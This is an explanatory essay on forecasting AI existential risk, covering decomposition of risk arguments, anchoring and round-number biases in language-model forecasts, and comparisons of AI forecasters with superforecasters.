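How a question divides up the possibilities matters as much as the number of steps. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks readers to think about avoiding a catastrophe, when they should think about reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Reaching that state may require many things to go right. If people list those requirements and multiply their probabilities, a long list lowers their estimate of the chance of survival rather than the chance of catastrophe.

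A forecast can combine steps with alternative routes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment as

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance of transformative AI and p₂ the chance that it takes over. The other two terms are the chances that the AI is not well aligned with human interests and that it is not open to correction. In this model, either failure makes a takeover harmful. If all four probabilities are 50%, the total is about 19%. It would be about 6% if the outcome required all four events.

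Listing the ways an outcome could happen can itself bias a forecast upward. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked people what share of deaths in the United States are from natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other people gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. Naming the parts makes each easier to imagine. A long list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe may therefore raise readers' estimates even if they already knew every item on it.

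People can also overlook routes that are missing from a list. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, and asked how often each was the cause. When the researchers removed several major causes from the diagram, the share for "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but people put it at only 14%.

Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, proposes bounding the risk from above and below by using what different arguments leave out. Arguments like Carlsmith's cover only some routes to catastrophe, so they give a lower bound. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne instead list four ways humanity could survive: technical progress stops, society stops it, AI systems have goals compatible with human survival, or people can detect and disable the dangerous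 ones. They multiply the chances that each of these fails. Overlooking a way to survive would make the estimate too high, so Dung treats their result as an upper bound.

Dung gives the example of many powerful AI systems that keep one another in check, although none has goals compatible with ours. Readers might overlook this scenario when they estimate the chance that human oversight succeeds. If one method's lower bound is above the other's upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

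The bounds hold only if the numbers in each list are accurate. If each of four survival stories has a 90% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones failed, the risk is 66%. A forecaster who shades each 90% down to 79% gets 39%, which is far too low to be an upper bound. Comparing the two lists can reveal an inconsistency, but agreement between them does not rule out a shared bias.

### Whether splitting a question improves accuracy

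Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong (1994) tested decomposition on quantities with known values. For example, a person might estimate a country's yearly haircuts by multiplying its population by the number of haircuts per person each year. In experiments with 280 people, decomposition improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it. For other quantities it often made the estimates worse, because people replaced one reasonable guess with several uncertain ones.

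This is encouraging for quantities such as the total computing power a future AI system will need. It is less relevant to Carlsmith's argument, which multiplies probabilities that depend on one another. Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin (1993) asked people for whole probability distributions, with and without breaking the quantities into parts, and did not find that decomposition made the distributions more accurate or better calibrated. The scenario training in the Good Judgment Project included decision trees and improved short-run forecasts, but it also taught other techniques.

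Decomposition can still reveal when a forecaster's beliefs conflict. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives an example from the 2022 tournament. The median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters also forecast several inputs to a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train such a system. With their inputs, the model gave a chance of about 35%.

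The superforecasters may have had good reasons to reject the model, which relies on a debatable comparison with the human brain. In that case, the gap shows which assumption to examine. Or they may have given a low direct estimate without considering what their own forecasts of cheaper computing implied. Asking them to explain the gap would help us tell which happened, whereas averaging 3.75% and 35% would hide the gap.

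## Anchoring in forecasts made by language models

Anchoring experiments on people usually need a separate group for each anchor. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can start each conversation with no record of the last one, so researchers can ask it the same question many times and change only one number. Any consistent difference in the answers must come from that number. Such tests are useful because language models now make forecasts and advise people who make them.

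### Changing one number in the prompt

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) used 62 questions from a prediction game, such as the temperature in Ottawa or Tesla's share price on a given day. Each question came with a fact, such as the temperature a week earlier. They then added a low or a high number, such as another player's forecast, and ran each version 30 times on three OpenAI models. The higher number produced a higher average answer in all but 11 of the 162 comparisons where the original fact was relevant. Nine of the 11 exceptions came from GPT-3.5, the weakest model. The average anchoring index was about 0.45 for GPT-4, compared with 0.61 for people in an earlier study of the same questions.

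Some of this movement may have been reasonable, since another player's forecast or last week's highest share price carries some information. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, separated anchoring from trust by presenting the same numbers either as the output of a random-number generator or as figures from a reliable source. For each of 50 quantities with known values, one anchor was 1.5 times the true value and the other was the true value divided by 1.5.

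The effect of anchors varied widely between models. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had an anchoring index of about 0.95 on a logarithmic scale, so anchors 2.25 times apart produced estimates about 2.15 times apart. The larger gpt-oss-120b had an index of only 0.04. Random numbers also had little effect on the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

A low anchoring index is weaker evidence of resistance to anchoring when the model can supply the right answer. In preliminary trials, GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini that Jhang tested gave the right answer so often that Jhang could not run the main anchoring tests on them as planned. The year in which machines will outperform people at every task is unknown, so a model that resists anchors on known quantities may not resist them on that question.

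*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, but remain susceptible when their confidence is low, even if their answers are accurate. This resembles the "noise" account of human anchoring, in which an anchor has more influence when people have only a vague idea of the quantity.

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models anchor less. Jhang cites a study by Huang and colleagues of 11 models, in which larger models and those trained to reason at length were less susceptible. Jhang also cites a study with a similar result for price negotiations. But in Lou and Sun's experiment, the two stronger models followed the anchors more consistently than the weakest one. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reports mostly positive anchoring effects in six open-source models, with large differences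 between them.

### Telling a model to resist

Lou and Sun tried four remedies on the 12 questions that came with an "expert" forecast. They told the models to reason step by step, to state general principles first, to ignore the forecast, or to reflect on their answers and correct them. None of these clearly helped. On one question, GPT-4's average answers differed by 12.7 units when the expert forecasts differed by 16. When the prompt told the model to ignore the forecasts, the gap between its answers was 13.9 units. That instruction described the number as an expert's answer, which may have increased the number's influence.

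Showing GPT-4 both the low and the high forecast worked better on eight of the questions, where its answers came close to those it gave with neither forecast, than on the other four, where they stayed far from them. On one of those four, GPT-4 answered 234,700 with no anchor and averaged about 522,600 and 381,500 with each anchor separately. With both anchors it averaged 453,500, almost exactly halfway between the two anchored answers. Two anchors may therefore help mainly when they lie on either side of a good estimate.

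For *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues tested 38 prompts on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, using 100 real forecasting questions that resolved in December 2024. The table compares some of the added instructions with a plain request for a probability. A positive change in the Brier score means lower accuracy.

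| Added instruction | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 points | – |
| Avoid anchoring | 11.9 points | +0.001 |
| Avoid round numbers | 14.1 points | +0.011 |
| Start from the base rate | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 points | +0.030 |

Only the harm from the Bayesian instruction was statistically significant. The instruction against anchoring left forecasts closer to 50% than any other prompt did. This instruction did not improve accuracy, but the experiment did not test whether it reduced anchoring, because the researchers did not plant high and low numbers in the questions.

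### Asking for several weighted estimates

Another possible remedy is to ask for five estimates in one answer, each with a weight for how likely it is to be right, and then take the weighted average. In one of Jhang's examples, GPT-6.1 Sol assigned a 2% probability to a statement about a stranger's job and hobby when asked directly. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of about 1.9%.

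Jhang's *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) used this method on everyday inferences, asking for a probability before and after the model received one more piece of information. In all 15 model set-ups, the weighted method reduced the share of answers at exactly 0% or 100%, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. Some of this reduction is arithmetic, because an average can be 100% only if every estimate given any weight is 100%. The answers also usually moved less after the new information, by up to 13.7 points. The inferences had no known correct probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the less extreme answers were better.

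Jhang's later paper tested the method against several biases, with mixed results. The anchoring index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b. Both comparisons are descriptive, and Jhang had not registered them as formal tests for those models.

Of the 45 tests that Jhang registered in advance, covering anchoring and other biases, 11 showed a reliable effect. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was harmful. When the prompt said that an outcome had happened and then asked for its probability, gpt-oss-120b's answers were about ten points further below 100% with five estimates than with one.

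A follow-up experiment tested separately the effects of asking the model for weights and of using those weights in the average. Asking for weights raised three measures of error by two to four percentage points. Once the model had given five weighted estimates, the results of averaging them with and without the weights differed by less than a tenth of a point. The longer request seems to have changed the estimates themselves.

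### Round numbers and answers near 50%

Language models use round numbers heavily. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer factual and mathematical questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its confidence ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions, but was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, on 42% of questions, and was right on 85% of those.

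Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the longer scale, so the longer scale's extra steps did not help. The experiment concerned confidence in answers, not forecasts. It provides no evidence that the newest models then available had stopped giving round numbers disproportionately often. It also shows that models do not generally default to 50%, since their most common values were mostly 90 or above.

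In forecasting, by contrast, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report in *AIA Forecaster* that language models hedge toward 50%. They give the example of a model answering 60% when the true probability is about 85%. In the compression formula with a centre of 50%, that corresponds to a g of about 0.23, which is severe compression. They think the hedging probably comes from training on human feedback, but this is a conjecture. Their system corrects for it by pushing its forecasts away from 50%.

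The same kind of correction made forecasts slightly worse in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), where each forecast was already an average of several. Multiplying the log-odds by √3, which turns 60% into 67%, raised the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. That multiplier would exactly undo compression with a g of 0.58, so these forecasts were probably less compressed than that.

Compression also varies with the subject. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a statistical database. Its developers therefore fitted a separate adjustment for each source.

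Even a cluster of forecasts near 50% can be justified. The typical forecast in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment was close to 50%, but some of the questions were about things such as whether a French airport would be warmer on one December day than a week earlier. About 50% is a sensible answer to that question without a weather forecast. Forecasts were further from 50% on questions from Metaculus, Polymarket and Wikipedia.

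### Models against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasts on questions about prediction markets and published statistics. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

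The superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences between the questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with human results that have not been updated. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges this weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

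Bots also nearly matched professional forecasters in a live contest on Metaculus. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Wilson reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Alexander writes that the next task is to learn how the bots' success declines on less conventional questions.

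ForecastBench also provides a large test of how a single number affects a model's forecast, because some models see the market's probability for the event in their prompt. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying a market price is often sensible, but these prices were typically ten days old.

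*The Copier Line* (2026), a forum analysis by the pseudonymous writer Dominus, compares the answers ForecastBench's own models gave to the same market questions with and without the market price. On an index where 100 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 50, their median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on balance the models' departures from it made their forecasts worse.

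### When people start from a model's number

A forecaster who asks a language model for a probability before forming a view may anchor on the answer, or may sensibly defer to it because of the model's record on short-run questions. One sign of anchoring is that people follow the model even when they have enough information to see that it is wrong.

Charvi Rastogi and colleagues tested this in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022). Participants predicted whether students would pass or fail while looking at a computer model's prediction. When they had more time, they disagreed more often with the model's wrong predictions. The researchers proposed giving people extra time on cases where the model's confidence is low. In the studies of river lengths and similar quantities, by contrast, time pressure made no clear difference to anchoring. One possible reason is that Rastogi's participants had details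 about each student to examine, whereas extra time does little for someone who can't recall anything more about a river. People forecasting advanced AI have plenty to read, but little of it could show them that a number is wrong.

Advice from a model can still help forecasters. In a 2024 experiment by Schoenegger, Peter Park and others, 991 people forecast short-run events with help from a language model. The researchers told one assistant to follow advice on good forecasting and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the assistants made the group's combined forecast worse by making people's answers more alike.

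The danger to groups of forecasters is therefore still a conjecture, but a simple example shows when it could arise. Suppose 50 people forecast when a technology will arrive, with unrelated errors that are typically ten years each. Their average is typically off by about 1.4 years. If they all move halfway toward the same model's date, which also has a typical error of ten years, each person's typical error falls to about seven years. But the typical error of their average rises to about five years, because every forecast now includes half of the model's error.

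The result changes if the forecasters already make similar mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the model's errors are unrelated to theirs, their average is off by about 7.1 years before they consult the model and 6.1 years afterwards. The second condition is doubtful, because models learn from the same articles and published forecasts that people read.

Asking a model the same question again may add little information. With only the relevant fact in the prompt, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave virtually the same number all 30 times in 78 of Lou and Sun's 108 tests. Alur and colleagues got more varied forecasts by having several copies of a model search for evidence separately. When they asked another copy to combine the forecasts, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a simple average. It did better when it looked for facts that could settle the disagreements.

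Using more systems doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals, while the ten best bots almost matched them. Weak bots may explain much of that difference, so it doesn't measure how similar the bots' errors were. Survey organisers could test whether shared advice makes people's forecasts less independent by asking forecasters to record an estimate before consulting a model, then name the model and enter a second estimate. If estimates from users of the same model moved closer together than estimates from users of different models, that would be direct evidence that the shared model drew them together.
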